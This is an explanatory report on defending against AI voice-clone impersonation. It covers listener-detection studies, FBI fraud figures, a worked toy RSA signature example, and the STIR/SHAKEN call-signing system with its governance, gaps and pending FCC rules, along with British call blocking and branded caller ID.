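# Authenticated communication as a defense against AI impersonation

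## What AI impersonation does and what authentication can prove

Authenticated communication is any exchange in which one side can check that the other controls a key, a phone number, an internet domain or an account tied to the identity it claims. A browser does this when it confirms that a page comes from a bank's own domain, and a phone company does it when it vouches for the number on an incoming call. Most of these tools predate the current wave of AI, but they matter more now because software can easily copy a person's voice, face or writing style. Impersonation (posing as a specific person or organization so that others believe or obey) therefore no longer requires skill at mimicry.

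In 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm sent almost a quarter of a million dollars to a scammer after a phone call from what sounded like his boss. He had recognized the boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Nautilus' *Is That Really Your Boss on the Phone?*. Like most people, he assumed without noticing that a caller who sounded like someone he knew was that person. That assumption worked well when it was hard to make a convincing copy of someone's voice.

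AI impersonation now also targets private households. In October 2026, a California mother lost $5,400 in a five-hour fake kidnapping that used a clone of her daughter's voice (WRKO, *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax*, 2026).

### How well people hear the difference

People tend to confuse whether a clip sounds like a particular person with whether it sounds human. An impersonator mainly needs the listener to get the speaker's identity wrong. Victims usually question whether the voice is synthetic only once they are suspicious.

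Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether listeners mistake a cloned voice for its source and whether they can tell cloned voices from real ones. They cloned 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, using two recorded prompts per speaker, and recruited 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person had spoken both, without being warned that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs made up of a clone and its source. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different speakers with similar voices. The remaining listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared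 with the 50% expected from guessing.

A newer and much larger test gives a lower figure for identity. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, with clones from another commercial system. Listeners judged a clone to be its source speaker 59% of the time. They matched two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time, because the recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts and people's voices vary from day to day. They judged two different people of the same gender, age bracket and accent group to be the same person 26% of the time. The rate for clones was therefore about three quarters of the way from the rate for similar strangers to the rate for the same person.

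Neither experiment quite matches the situation of a mother on the phone. Listeners could not name the speaker in 78% of Tang and Groh's judgments, and people match familiar voices better than unfamiliar ones. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to testing the family case. It put seven pairs of relatives or friends through a simulated scam call, with a cloned familiar voice calling from a number the victim trusted. Participants found the call highly persuasive, but this evidence comes from interviews with 14 people and provides no error rate.

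People are worse at telling AI voices from human ones than "spot the deepfake" tips suggest. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 40 real voices and 40 clones to 50 British listeners, who called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the real recordings, which probably made them sound a little less human. Listeners also did poorly with scam scripts in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), where 22 people heard 16 short scam-call clips, half of them synthetic, and classified 37.5% correctly. That sample is tiny, and the synthetic voices were generic rather than clones of specific people.

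Listeners also mistake real voices for fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online listening game with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems and compared the results with a 2021 round of the same game. Players spotted fakes about as often as before (71.2%, against 72.9% in 2021), although they caught only 61.3% of those from commercial systems. Their recognition of real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Two of the three collections that supplied the real clips postdate the 2021 round, so differences in the recordings may explain some of that drop. If the rest reflects greater suspicion, people may also disbelieve honest callers, such as a daughter who really is in trouble.

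Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players, who got immediate feedback, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, then stopped improving at around twenty. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but not their accuracy. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the synthetic passages in recordings. They warned some of them about a malicious actor and, in some conditions, showed a label vouching for the source. Neither the warning nor the label had a main effect on accuracy.

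Voice cloning is cheap and needs little recorded speech. ElevenLabs offered instant cloning from $5 a month when Barrington and colleagues wrote. They report that the man who made the fake Biden robocall, which told New Hampshire voters in January 2024 to stay away from the primary, got $150 for the audio. According to Notebookcheck, a technology site, a recognizable likeness takes a few seconds of speech, and a clone that stays convincing through a phone call takes roughly ten to sixty seconds of clean, connected speech. Lavan and colleagues used about four minutes per speaker, and many people have posted more than that.

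### What the FBI counted

The best official loss figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received roughly a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. Investment fraud accounts for about $632 million of the AI-linked losses, and business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated account to redirect a payment, for about $30 million. Victims of distress calls, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, reported losses of a little over $5 million, which the FBI counts under confidence and romance fraud.

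| Crime type | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135m | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929m | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7.1m | 0.9% |

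These AI figures are almost certainly too low. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it mentions AI, so the count depends on what the victim noticed. Someone completely fooled by a clone has no reason to mention AI, and an email written by a chatbot looks like any other email. The FBI notes that many victims do not realize how much AI was involved. Fraud also often goes unreported, according to AARP, the American organization for older people.

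The FBI's count can also be too high, a problem that gets less attention. Under its definition, a complaint about a bogus fund that advertised "AI trading" would count as AI-related even if nobody impersonated anyone. That could affect the $632 million that makes up most of the total. The FBI did not capture AI mentions in earlier years, so the data cannot show a trend.

Still, complaints mentioning AI account for just under 1% of the combined $6 billion lost to business email compromise, tech support and government impersonation, the three categories in the table that consist mostly of posing as someone else. Even if the true share were ten times higher, about 90% of the money would have gone to impersonators who did not use AI. A criminal inside a supplier's real mailbox needs no voice clone, and a fake tax inspector does not need to sound like a particular inspector because the victim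 has never heard one. Cloning helps most when the victim knows the voice, but impersonation of relatives and close colleagues is a small part of what gets reported.

One advantage of authentication is that checking whether the caller controls the right key works the same way against a voice clone, a human mimic and a stranger with a script.

### Why detecting fakes is a different defense

An alternative is software that detects synthetic speech. Müller and Choong's detector classified 94.5% of clips correctly, far better than their human players. But its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer families of voice generator, and such detectors are known to do poorly on generators they were not trained on. When cloned voices are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber the clones caught. For example, one call in a thousand might use a cloned voice, and a detector might be right 94.5% of the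 time on clones and genuine calls alike. In 100,000 calls, it would catch about 95 of the 100 clones and raise a false alarm on about 5,500 genuine calls.

Detection also tests only whether a voice is synthetic, while the listener wants to know whether the call comes from the person it seems to come from. A test for synthetic speech would pass a human impersonator and fail someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a clone of their own voice. For confirming who is calling, a synthetic voice with proof of origin is better than a natural voice without it.

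### Keys, signatures and certificates

A voice is a poor credential because anyone who hears it can copy it. Cryptographic authentication relies on a secret that its owner can use without revealing it. This secret is a number called a private key, and it is linked to a second number, the public key, which anyone may have.

In a toy example, an invented supplier called Halden Timber wants a builder to be able to check its messages. The company's software picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. Halden's public key is the pair (33, 3). To find the private key, the software uses the primes to calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The private key is 7, because multiplying it by the 3 in the public key gives 21, which is one more than a multiple of 20.

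To sign the message "4", Halden raises 4 to the power of its private key, 7, and divides the result by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384, the remainder is 16, which is the digital signature. To check it, the builder raises 16 to the power of 3, from the public key, and also divides by 33. Since 16³ = 4,096, the remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the signature is valid. If a fraudster changes the message to "9" on the way, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails. The builder can check the signature without knowing the private key.

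With numbers this small, anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. Real keys of this type, called RSA keys, use a product more than 600 digits long, and no publicly known method can split one in a practical amount of time. Real software also signs a short fingerprint of the message, so a signature can cover a file of any length.

The builder still needs to know that (33, 3) is Halden's key and not the fraudster's. A certificate provides this assurance. It is a signed statement that the key belongs to Halden, from an issuer that the builder's software already trusts. The software checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which may come with a certificate from a higher issuer. The chain ends at a root key that the maker of the browser or operating system installed in advance. The builder is therefore relying on that company to have chosen its roots sensibly, and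 on each issuer to have checked what it signed.

A valid signature does not prove that a message is new. An eavesdropper who records Halden's message "4" with its signature 16 can send both again next month, and both will check out. This is called a replay. For stored messages, the usual remedy is to include a date or serial number in the signed text. For live contact, it is a challenge and response, in which the builder sends a fresh random number and asks Halden to sign it. If the challenge is 2, Halden computes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 29, and the builder confirms that 29³ leaves 2. The eavesdropper has only the old signature, 16, which fails because it works out to 4. Real challenges are long enough never to repeat.

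A fresh challenge does not stop a relay attack, in which the fraudster forwards the challenge to the real Halden and passes back the answer. Preventing this requires binding the answer to the party that asked for it, as passkeys do for website logins.

### Three questions about any request

Suppose the builder gets a message with a valid signature and certificate: "We have changed banks, please pay invoice 118 to this account." The message raises three questions: who controls the key, who is tied to that key, and whether the request is honest.

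Verifying a digital signature proves that the signer controlled the key, but it proves nothing else. This proof is far more reliable than a person's ability to recognize a voice. However, a thief with the bookkeeper's unlocked laptop, or malware running on it, can produce signatures as valid as the bookkeeper's.

An institution, such as a certificate issuer, phone company, bank or employer, records who a key belongs to. Nothing about the numbers 33 and 3 connects them to a timber yard, so someone at the institution had to check company papers, a phone contract or an employee's badge and write the connection down. The institution can make mistakes when it first enrolls Halden, and again when somebody calls to say that the old key is lost. A fraudster can also follow the proper procedure to enroll under a name that looks like Halden's. The builder would then be dealing with the wrong firm,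 even though the signature verifies and the certificate is accurate.

Neither can prove that a request is honest. Halden's real bookkeeper, using the real key, may be stealing from the company, or may be passing on in good faith an account number that came from a fraudster. Investment fraud shows the same limit on a large scale. The operator of a fake trading platform can own its domain and hold a valid certificate for it, and the victim logs in to their own bank and sends the money personally, so every check passes. Institutions can make dishonesty riskier because the police can look up a verified name, but that helps only after the fraud, and only if the name leads them to the person responsible.

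### Four directions of proof

Who needs to prove something to whom changes the problem a good deal, mostly because of what the checking side already has.

Authentication is best developed for customers proving their identity to a firm. The firm has a record from the day the account opened and can store a public key in it. Some firms still accept a voice as proof, however, and Tang and Groh expect that a bank's voice-recognition system trained in the usual way would probably mistake a cloned voice for the customer's.

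When a firm calls a customer, the customer typically has no stored key or directory for verifying the caller, and little time to check. Public offices have the same problem. Police described a case in October 2026 in which scammers had cloned a sheriff's voice (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). The person who answers has to rely on a third party, often the phone companies, which sign calling numbers under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN.

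Colleagues can authenticate each other more easily, because their employer knows who works there and can issue everyone a key. The engineering firm Arup had that advantage in principle, but still lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

Two private people have no issuer or staff directory to rely on, but a mother and daughter, for example, have known each other for a long time and can agree beforehand on a way to verify each other. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw a family code word as the most readily available defense.

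## Proving which number a call comes from

People receiving a call usually have only the number on the screen to tell them who is calling, and the old phone network could not check it. The phone company where a call started sent the number as plain data, and the company at the other end displayed it. Spoofing means falsifying this number. Some spoofing is legal, for example when a business shows its main line on calls from its other numbers. Fraudsters spoof numbers to make a call seem to come from the victim's bank or a relative's phone.

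The main American defense is the signing of calling numbers under STIR/SHAKEN. STIR is a set of protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and SHAKEN is the phone industry's specification for using them. The TRACED Act of 2019 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to mandate STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of phone networks by June 30, 2021.

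Phone companies do all the signing and checking in this system, and the two people on the call hold no keys. The called person therefore gets one company's claim about its customer, in a form that another company can verify.

### One call, step by step

Suppose Halden Timber, the invented supplier, buys its office line from Northline, an invented American phone company. Halden's bookkeeper calls the builder, whose mobile service comes from Westbrook, another invented company.

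Northline first has to grade how much it knows about the caller as A, B or C. The standards call this grade an attestation level. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals also known as FCC 26-32, describes the three levels roughly as follows.

| Grade | What the signing company claims | When Halden's call would get it |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the internet-based network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to this number | Northline assigned the number to Halden |
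| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | Halden shows a number from another phone company, and Northline has not asked for proof |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | The call reaches Northline from a phone company abroad |

Many legitimate calls get a B or a C, because those grades mean only that the signing company does not know enough to rule out spoofing.

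Northline's software then writes a short token called a PASSporT. The token contains the calling number, the called number, the time, the grade, an identifier that helps investigators trace the call, and the web address of Northline's certificate. In plain words, Halden's token might read "from 202-555-0143, to 303-555-0178, December 1 at 9:30:05, grade A." Northline signs the token with its private key and puts the token and signature into the Identity header, a field in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) message that sets up the call. SIP is the usual protocol for starting and ending calls over the internet.

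Other companies may carry the call before it reaches Westbrook, and they should pass the header on unchanged. Westbrook's software fetches the certificate from the address in the token. It checks that an approved issuer signed the certificate and that the certificate is still valid, then uses the public key inside to check Northline's signature. Finally, it checks that both phone numbers in the token match the call's and that the token's timestamp is recent, usually within a minute.

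Westbrook does not send Halden's phone a fresh challenge, so those comparisons are needed to guard against replays. If the bookkeeper calls a fraudster, the fraudster receives a genuine token for Halden's number but cannot use it to fool the builder, because the token lists the fraudster's number as the destination and goes stale within about a minute.

The FCC's account of the signing step is misleading. The commission writes that companies authenticate a call by "encrypting certain information" about it, and that the company at the far end uses a public key to decrypt it. Encryption hides a message from anyone without the right key, but every company along the route can read a PASSporT. The confusion is understandable, because in the toy RSA example the builder recovered Halden's message from the signature, which looks a lot like decryption. PASSporTs use a different kind of signature,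 based on elliptic curves, and checking one shows only whether it is valid.

Even a correct A applies only to the number, not to the person calling. The FCC acknowledges in its fact sheet *Call Branding FNPRM* (2025) that STIR/SHAKEN can help people identify a faked number but does not tell them who is calling. Call branding, which adds a checked name or logo, is meant to fill that gap. A fraudster can rent a number, call the builder with a clone of the bookkeeper's voice and get an accurate A. If the system works, the fraudster cannot get an A while showing the number that the builder has saved under Halden's name. That helps, but only if the builder knows the number and notices when a call shows a different one.

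### Who may sign

Northline needs a certificate before it can sign calls, and three kinds of organization control access to one. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, or STI-GA, sets the rules. The phone industry founded it in 2018, and its board members come from the carriers and their trade groups. A policy administrator, currently the company iconectiv, applies the rules and gives approved phone companies a service provider token. This token is a permit, separate from the PASSporT on each call. Northline shows the permit to a certification authority, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, and Northline needs a valid permit to get each new one.

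To get the permit, a phone company needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, an Operating Company Number, and a listing in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. In that listing, the company certifies that it signs its calls or follows the FCC's rules for limiting illegal ones. The FCC now considers these checks too weak because they don't evaluate whether the applicant is a legitimate company. A sham phone company with its paperwork in order can therefore enroll.

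For 2026, the STI-GA charges each company 0.002705% of its revenue, with a minimum of $450 and a maximum of $97,500 a year. A company with $100 million in revenue would owe about $2,700, and one with less than roughly $16.6 million would owe the minimum. These are small sums for a phone company, which suggests that the fee is not what keeps small carriers from signing calls.

Membership grew quickly in 2025, mainly because the rules changed. The STI-GA reports that more than 550 companies joined that year, up from a little over 100 in 2024, bringing the total to more than 1,900. Phone companies used to be able to sign with a contractor's certificate, so the signature could identify the contractor instead of the company that knew the caller. The FCC (2025) ended that practice with a final rule that took effect on September 18, 2025. A company may still hire someone to do the technical work,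 but it has to choose the grades itself and sign with its own certificate.

The Robocall Mitigation Database listed 10,872 voice providers on April 21, 2026, so fewer than one in five of them could sign calls under their own name. This comparison is rough because the database also includes companies that have no duty to sign, such as those that do not control the network equipment involved.

A permit is only useful if a company can lose it. In 2025, the administrator revoked 99 permits for unpaid fees and restored 40 of them after payment. It also revoked 99 for missing revenue data and restored 20. A further seven companies lost their permits after the FCC deleted their database filings in a purge of more than 2,000. The STI-GA had identified 52 of the purged filings as potential removals from the signing system.

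According to the FCC, the STI-GA has never permanently revoked a permit on its own initiative except over fees or revenue data, though it has acted after FCC enforcement. It has also taken up some complaints about improper grades and reports that those companies fixed the problem. The FCC thinks the STI-GA "may be too forgiving". The STI-GA says it is cautious because companies merge, refile under an affiliate's name or correct their paperwork, so a hasty revocation could hit the wrong firm. That is a reasonable argument for caution over database filings, but a weaker one for companies that keep giving robocalls an A.

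Certification authorities have faced even less discipline. The FCC knows of no authority that the STI-GA has suspended or removed, although FCC staff have heard anecdotal evidence that some authorities issue a disproportionate number of the certificates behind improperly graded calls. There were 15 authorities at the start of 2025. One closed that year, and the FCC counted 11 by April 2026. FCC staff think the departures were voluntary.

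### How many calls carry a signature

Transaction Network Services (TNS, 2026) reports that 85% of the traffic between the seven largest American carriers was signed in 2025, and that 93% of those signed calls had an A attestation, which implies that nearly four in five calls between these carriers had an A. TNS counts AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon in this group. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5% of traffic was signed.

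TransNexus, a telecom software company, instead counts the calls that its customers, hundreds of phone companies, receive from other phone companies. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of those calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company has seen. The share was 42.3% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026).

The share that arrives with an A is lower, at 33.8% in August. Another 5.7% had a B and 8.0% a C. These total only 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain the missing seven points, which may be calls whose signature failed the check or had no readable grade. A phone company that put through only calls with an A would have turned away about two-thirds of the traffic TransNexus saw.

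Both companies sell products related to the problems they measure. TransNexus sells signing software, robocall prevention and branded calling. TNS sells call analytics and, since January 2026, a service that moves small carriers off their old equipment, the remedy its own data supports. That is a reason to treat the exact percentages with some care, though both data sets show a large gap.

The FCC's Second Triennial Report, published in 2025, assesses how well the system works. In FCC 26-32, the commission cites it to show that phone companies feed the grades into the software that decides which calls to block or label, and that wrong grades make those decisions less accurate. The comments that companies and consumer groups filed for the report point to the same weaknesses as the vendors' data. According to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, eight filers blamed old parts of the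 network for undermining the system and five blamed improper A grades. The commission also relies on industry numbers to argue that companies misuse the grades, so the official and commercial evidence is less independent than it looks.

### Signatures that disappear on the way

Much of the American phone network still runs on older technology that does not use SIP and has no place for an Identity header. If Northline signs Halden's call and passes it to a company with older equipment, the call continues without its signature. The builder's company then receives an unsigned call, even if it and Northline have done everything right. *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, from the trade group Cloud Communications Alliance, calls these links a leading cause of unsigned calls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that only 44.4% of calls arrived with a signature and names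 these links as a suspected cause.

This explains a good part of the gap between large and small carriers, because large carriers mostly exchange calls over the internet. In GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), a summary from the mobile industry's trade association, TNS blames the gap on small carriers' slow move away from older switches, and cites their costs and limited technical staff. The law also allows the delay, because it requires carriers to sign calls only on the internet-based parts of their networks. For the older parts, they only have to take reasonable steps toward some form of call authentication, which they can do by taking part in work on a solution.

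This also hurts small firms that buy their phone service from such carriers. Their legitimate calls are more likely to arrive unsigned, and the firms cannot fix this themselves.

Westbrook's software also cannot tell whether an unsigned call lost its signature on an old link, came from a company that never signs, or came from one that deliberately left the signature off. Nearly half of the calls in TransNexus' data are currently unsigned, and most of those are presumably honest, so blocking every unsigned call would stop many legitimate calls along with the fraudulent ones.

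The FCC (2025) has proposed giving carriers with older networks two years to upgrade or adopt a substitute that preserves the caller's authentication. One option would be to send the authentication token over the internet while the call takes the old route, so that the receiving carrier can retrieve the token and match it to the call.

### Calls from abroad and SIM boxes

A foreign call usually enters the United States through a gateway company, which has no relationship with the caller. If the call arrives unsigned, the gateway company signs it with a C. Investigators can use the signature to find which American company let the call in, but the called person learns almost nothing about the number from it. A foreign call showing an American number might come from an overseas call center working for a real bank, or from a scammer who typed the number in. The FCC describes calls from abroad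 as a major source of illegal calls.

The STI-GA decided in 2025 that a phone company's location should not prevent it from signing calls directly, provided it signs only those from American numbers. That is reasonable, since what matters is whether the signer knows who holds the number. But the authority must then supervise companies that American regulators may struggle to reach.

SIM boxes avoid the foreign route. A SIM box is a rack of SIM cards connected to the internet. An overseas scam center can send its calls to a box in Ohio, for example, which places each one over the local mobile network like an ordinary cellphone. The mobile carrier sees its own subscriber calling from that subscriber's number, so it signs the call with an A. TNS gives this as one reason an A has become less reassuring.

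In this case, the number on the victim's screen is real and belongs to one of the SIM cards, so the scammer cannot show the bank's number or the daughter's. But a local mobile number in good standing is enough for a story such as "I lost my phone, this is my new number". Checking signatures cannot expose the scam, because the number isn't forged. The carrier has to notice the behavior instead, for example dozens of SIM cards that never leave one building, call strangers all day and hardly ever receive a call.

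### Robocalls with an A

The grades are the system's weakest point because the company that assigns them also earns money from the calls. Numeracle, a firm that helps businesses manage their caller identity, told the FCC that phone companies earn more when they carry more calls, which gives them a reason not to look too closely at a customer who makes millions of them.

The fake Biden robocall is the best-known example. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom, a phone company, had given an A, the highest grade, to 3,978 of the spoofed calls. Their signatures were valid, even though the voice was cloned and the caller had no right to use the number.

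TransNexus tracks the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls. In August 2026, 71% of the calls these ten signed had an A attestation and 27% a C. The share with an A was 98.6% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) and 97.4% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026), but only 63.8% in April, when another 30.1% had a B. With only ten companies in the group, one can probably change the average a lot, so one month's figures are not very informative. Because the ranking uses the share of robocalls rather than their number, even a tiny company can make the list.

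These numbers don't show how many of the grades were wrong. A robocaller who rents numbers from a phone company that has checked the paperwork qualifies for an A, even if the calls are illegal. TransNexus still finds that robocalls are rarer among calls with an A than among calls with a C, so the grade has some value.

Calls that could not have deserved an A are better evidence of false grades. TNS looked at calls that showed invalid numbers, which no customer can have a right to use. In the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to around 8% of such calls, and other carriers gave one to 57%. The American Bankers Association and its allies analyzed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. The share with a false grade is somewhat lower, because a carrier that gives a B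 makes no claim about the number, so the B may be technically correct. But a spoofed call with a B still shows the customer the bank's real number, and signing should prevent this kind of attack.

Most illegal calls seem to come through a few dozen carriers. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, reported to the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analyzed, and 45 carriers for 90%. If that is right, removing those carriers would do more good than getting a thousand more to sign their calls, though the benefit wouldn't last if their owners could return under new names.

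### What the FCC has proposed, and what is final

On May 20, 2026, the FCC adopted FCC 26-32, a notice of proposed rulemaking that sets out its plan for dealing with most of these failures. The vote was to publish draft rules and ask for comments. Headlines such as TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* (2026) are easy to misread as saying that the rules are final, but the TransNexus article describes them as proposed, and the FCC's press release (2026) has "proposes" in its title.

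Under the draft, every phone company would have to investigate the companies that hand it calls. It would collect their legal names, real office addresses, the names of anyone who owns 10% or more, and information on any criminal or regulatory investigations in the past five years. It would then have to verify these details, monitor the companies' traffic and cut off likely sources of illegal calls. The FCC argues that checking phone companies is more practical than checking callers, because the country has fewer than 11,000 phone companies but 471 million phone connections.

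The STI-GA would have to run similar checks on companies applying for a permit and on those that already have one. It would also have to consider informal tips and report to the FCC on its enforcement every quarter. The FCC asks whether ten business days is a reasonable limit for acting on evidence, since a bad company can send many calls in that time.

TransNexus considers another proposal perhaps the most consequential. Many callers buy their service from a reseller, while the wholesaler behind it puts the call onto the network and signs it. The wholesaler knows the reseller but may not know the caller. Under the draft, the reseller would have to choose the grade, since it has the customer's contract. This gives the decision to the company with the best information, but it would also let a dishonest reseller grade its own customers.

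The draft would also require companies to block unsigned internet calls at every point along the route, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A call that arrives over an old link would get a new signature from the next company able to sign it. That company usually doesn't know the caller, so the new grade would presumably be a C. Blocking would then close the gap in coverage without restoring the original information about the number.

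The FCC also wants to end two minor exemptions, for small satellite phone companies and for companies that cannot get a permit. In the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025), staff counted 105 database filings from companies that said they could not get a permit, about 1% of the total, and many did not fully explain why. The much larger exemption for older networks comes from the TRACED Act itself.

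None of this appears to be final as of early December 2026. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), which set out further drafts in July, still described the May measures as proposals. The investigation duties would start at least 12 months after a final rule is published, so they cannot take effect before December 2027.

The FCC has also finished rules on access to phone numbers. Its final rule on internet phone companies that get numbers directly, without going through another carrier, took effect on March 19 (FCC, 2026). In November the commission added national security certifications and a stricter authorization process for these companies, including those already authorized (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). It also voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access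 (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). These rules do not change how anyone signs a call, but they could reduce one kind of abuse that signing cannot prevent, in which a phone company obtains genuine numbers, rents them to fraudsters and gives their calls an accurate A attestation.

### Canada signs, Britain blocks

Canada followed the American approach. Its regulator has required phone companies to sign internet-based calls since November 30, 2021, and the country has its own governance authority. Because the mandate covers only internet-based calls, older links cause the same trouble there. Calls that cross the border are also a problem, because a Canadian company that receives a signed American call needs to trust the American issuers. At the end of 2025, the STI-GA was still working on a system to automate that check, with release planned for early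 2026. It is also hiring an outside firm to run background checks on any foreign governance authority that wants to connect. Two neighbors with the same standards have needed more than four years for this, so worldwide signing is a long way off.

In February 2024 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, decided against call signing for the time being and chose to strengthen its blocking rules instead. British phone companies have to block most calls that arrive from abroad showing a British landline number, since few genuine calls fit that description. They also block calls showing a number on a "do not originate" list, which includes bank helplines that only receive calls.

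Blocking works on old equipment and doesn't require cooperation from the phone company where the call began. The person answering doesn't have to interpret a mark on the screen. For a British pensioner, the main benefit is that an overseas scam center finds it harder to display the bank's own number, and the pensioner doesn't have to do anything.

The rule is harder to apply to mobile numbers. A British traveler calling home from Spain can legitimately use a British number, so the phone company at the border has to check whether the phone is really roaming before it blocks the call. A border rule also doesn't stop spoofing that starts inside the country. When an illegal call gets through, it carries no signature identifying the company that let it in, so investigators have to trace it back from one phone company to the next.

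## Proving who is calling

An A grade on a call to the builder means the number is probably genuine, but not that it belongs to Halden Timber. If the builder has saved the number, the phone shows the saved name. For other numbers, American phone companies have long looked up a name in outside databases. Companies and trade groups told the FCC in 2023 that these databases are unreliable and that some callers plant misleading names in them, according to the agency's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025). The databases are still the only widespread source of caller names.

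There are three better ways to find out who is calling. Phone companies can verify the caller's name and send it with the call. The person being called can confirm the call through another channel, such as a bank's app or a call back to a known number. Or the two phones can run a cryptographic check within the call.

### A checked name on the screen

CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, has a call branding service, Branded Calling ID. Under CTIA's *Branded Calling ID Best Practices* (2023), Halden would enroll through an onboarding company, giving its legal name, website, tax or Dun & Bradstreet number, billing address, a contact with a work email, and the phone numbers it wants to use. A vetting agent compares these with outside records and checks that Halden may use the display name, logo and stated reason for the call, such as "Delivery update".

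The name has to be legally registered somewhere in the United States, and the logo has to be a registered trademark. The agent rejects firms that show signs of fraud or of using another company's details. It also rejects firms in financial distress, whose warning signs include unpaid bills, natural disasters and fires, so it may reject Halden without suspecting any dishonesty.

When the bookkeeper calls, Northline's software requests a token from a signing agent. TransNexus, which sells this service, describes the token as an ordinary call-signing PASSporT with the approved name, logo and reason for the call added, signed with a certificate from CTIA's system. The added fields follow the Rich Call Data standard. Westbrook checks the signature and passes the name and logo to the builder's phone. Halden's branding doesn't appear if the call is graded below A or an old link strips the signature.

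The vetting agent checks firms before they are approved but does not monitor what their callers say, and T-Mobile's *Branded Calling Guidelines* (2026) state that approval is neither a guarantee nor an endorsement. However, T-Mobile requires new vetting whenever a firm changes its name, logo, reason for calling or numbers, which should stop a fraudster from enrolling as a florist and later switching to a bank's name.

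Branded calling coverage is still partial. Twilio, which places calls for other businesses, opened branded calling to all its customers in July 2026, but only for calls to T-Mobile and Verizon phones (Twilio, *US Branded Calling is now Generally Available*, 2026). Landlines still rely on the old databases. Most honest callers don't have a logo, so a missing one is not evidence of fraud.

The published evidence on branded calling measures whether people answer, not whether fewer are defrauded. In a TNS survey that the FCC cites, 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name, 76% if it also showed a logo, and 78% if it showed the name, logo and reason for the call. These are stated intentions, and TNS sells branded calling. If branding does make people more likely to answer, it would also help any fraudster who gets past the vetting.

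### Letting the firm hold a key

Delegate certificates address a problem that arises when a firm uses several phone companies. Suppose Halden hires another company to make its delivery calls. That company's phone provider has never dealt with Halden, so it has no reason to believe that Halden's name and number belong on the calls.

Halden can obtain a delegate certificate for its own numbers from whoever assigned them. Halden or its contractor can then use the certificate to sign a token containing the name. The certificate can restrict what its holder may sign, for example to the vetted name alone. The phone provider checks the token before adding its own signature. The proof therefore starts one step closer to the caller than it does with ordinary call signing.

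The FCC has asked whether it should require delegate certificates when there is a reseller between the caller and the company that signs the call. The question is part of a set of call branding proposals it adopted on October 28, 2025, with comments due by February 3, 2026 (Covington's *FCC Seeking Comment on Issues Related to Caller ID and TCPA Compliance* (2025)).

The FCC's central proposal applies to phone companies that choose to show customers when a call has an A-level attestation, for instance with a green checkmark. These companies would also have to show a verified caller name, because people may take a checkmark alone to mean that the call is not a scam. The caller's phone company would have to take reasonable steps to verify the name. A company could also comply by dropping the checkmark, and the FCC asks whether companies would do that.

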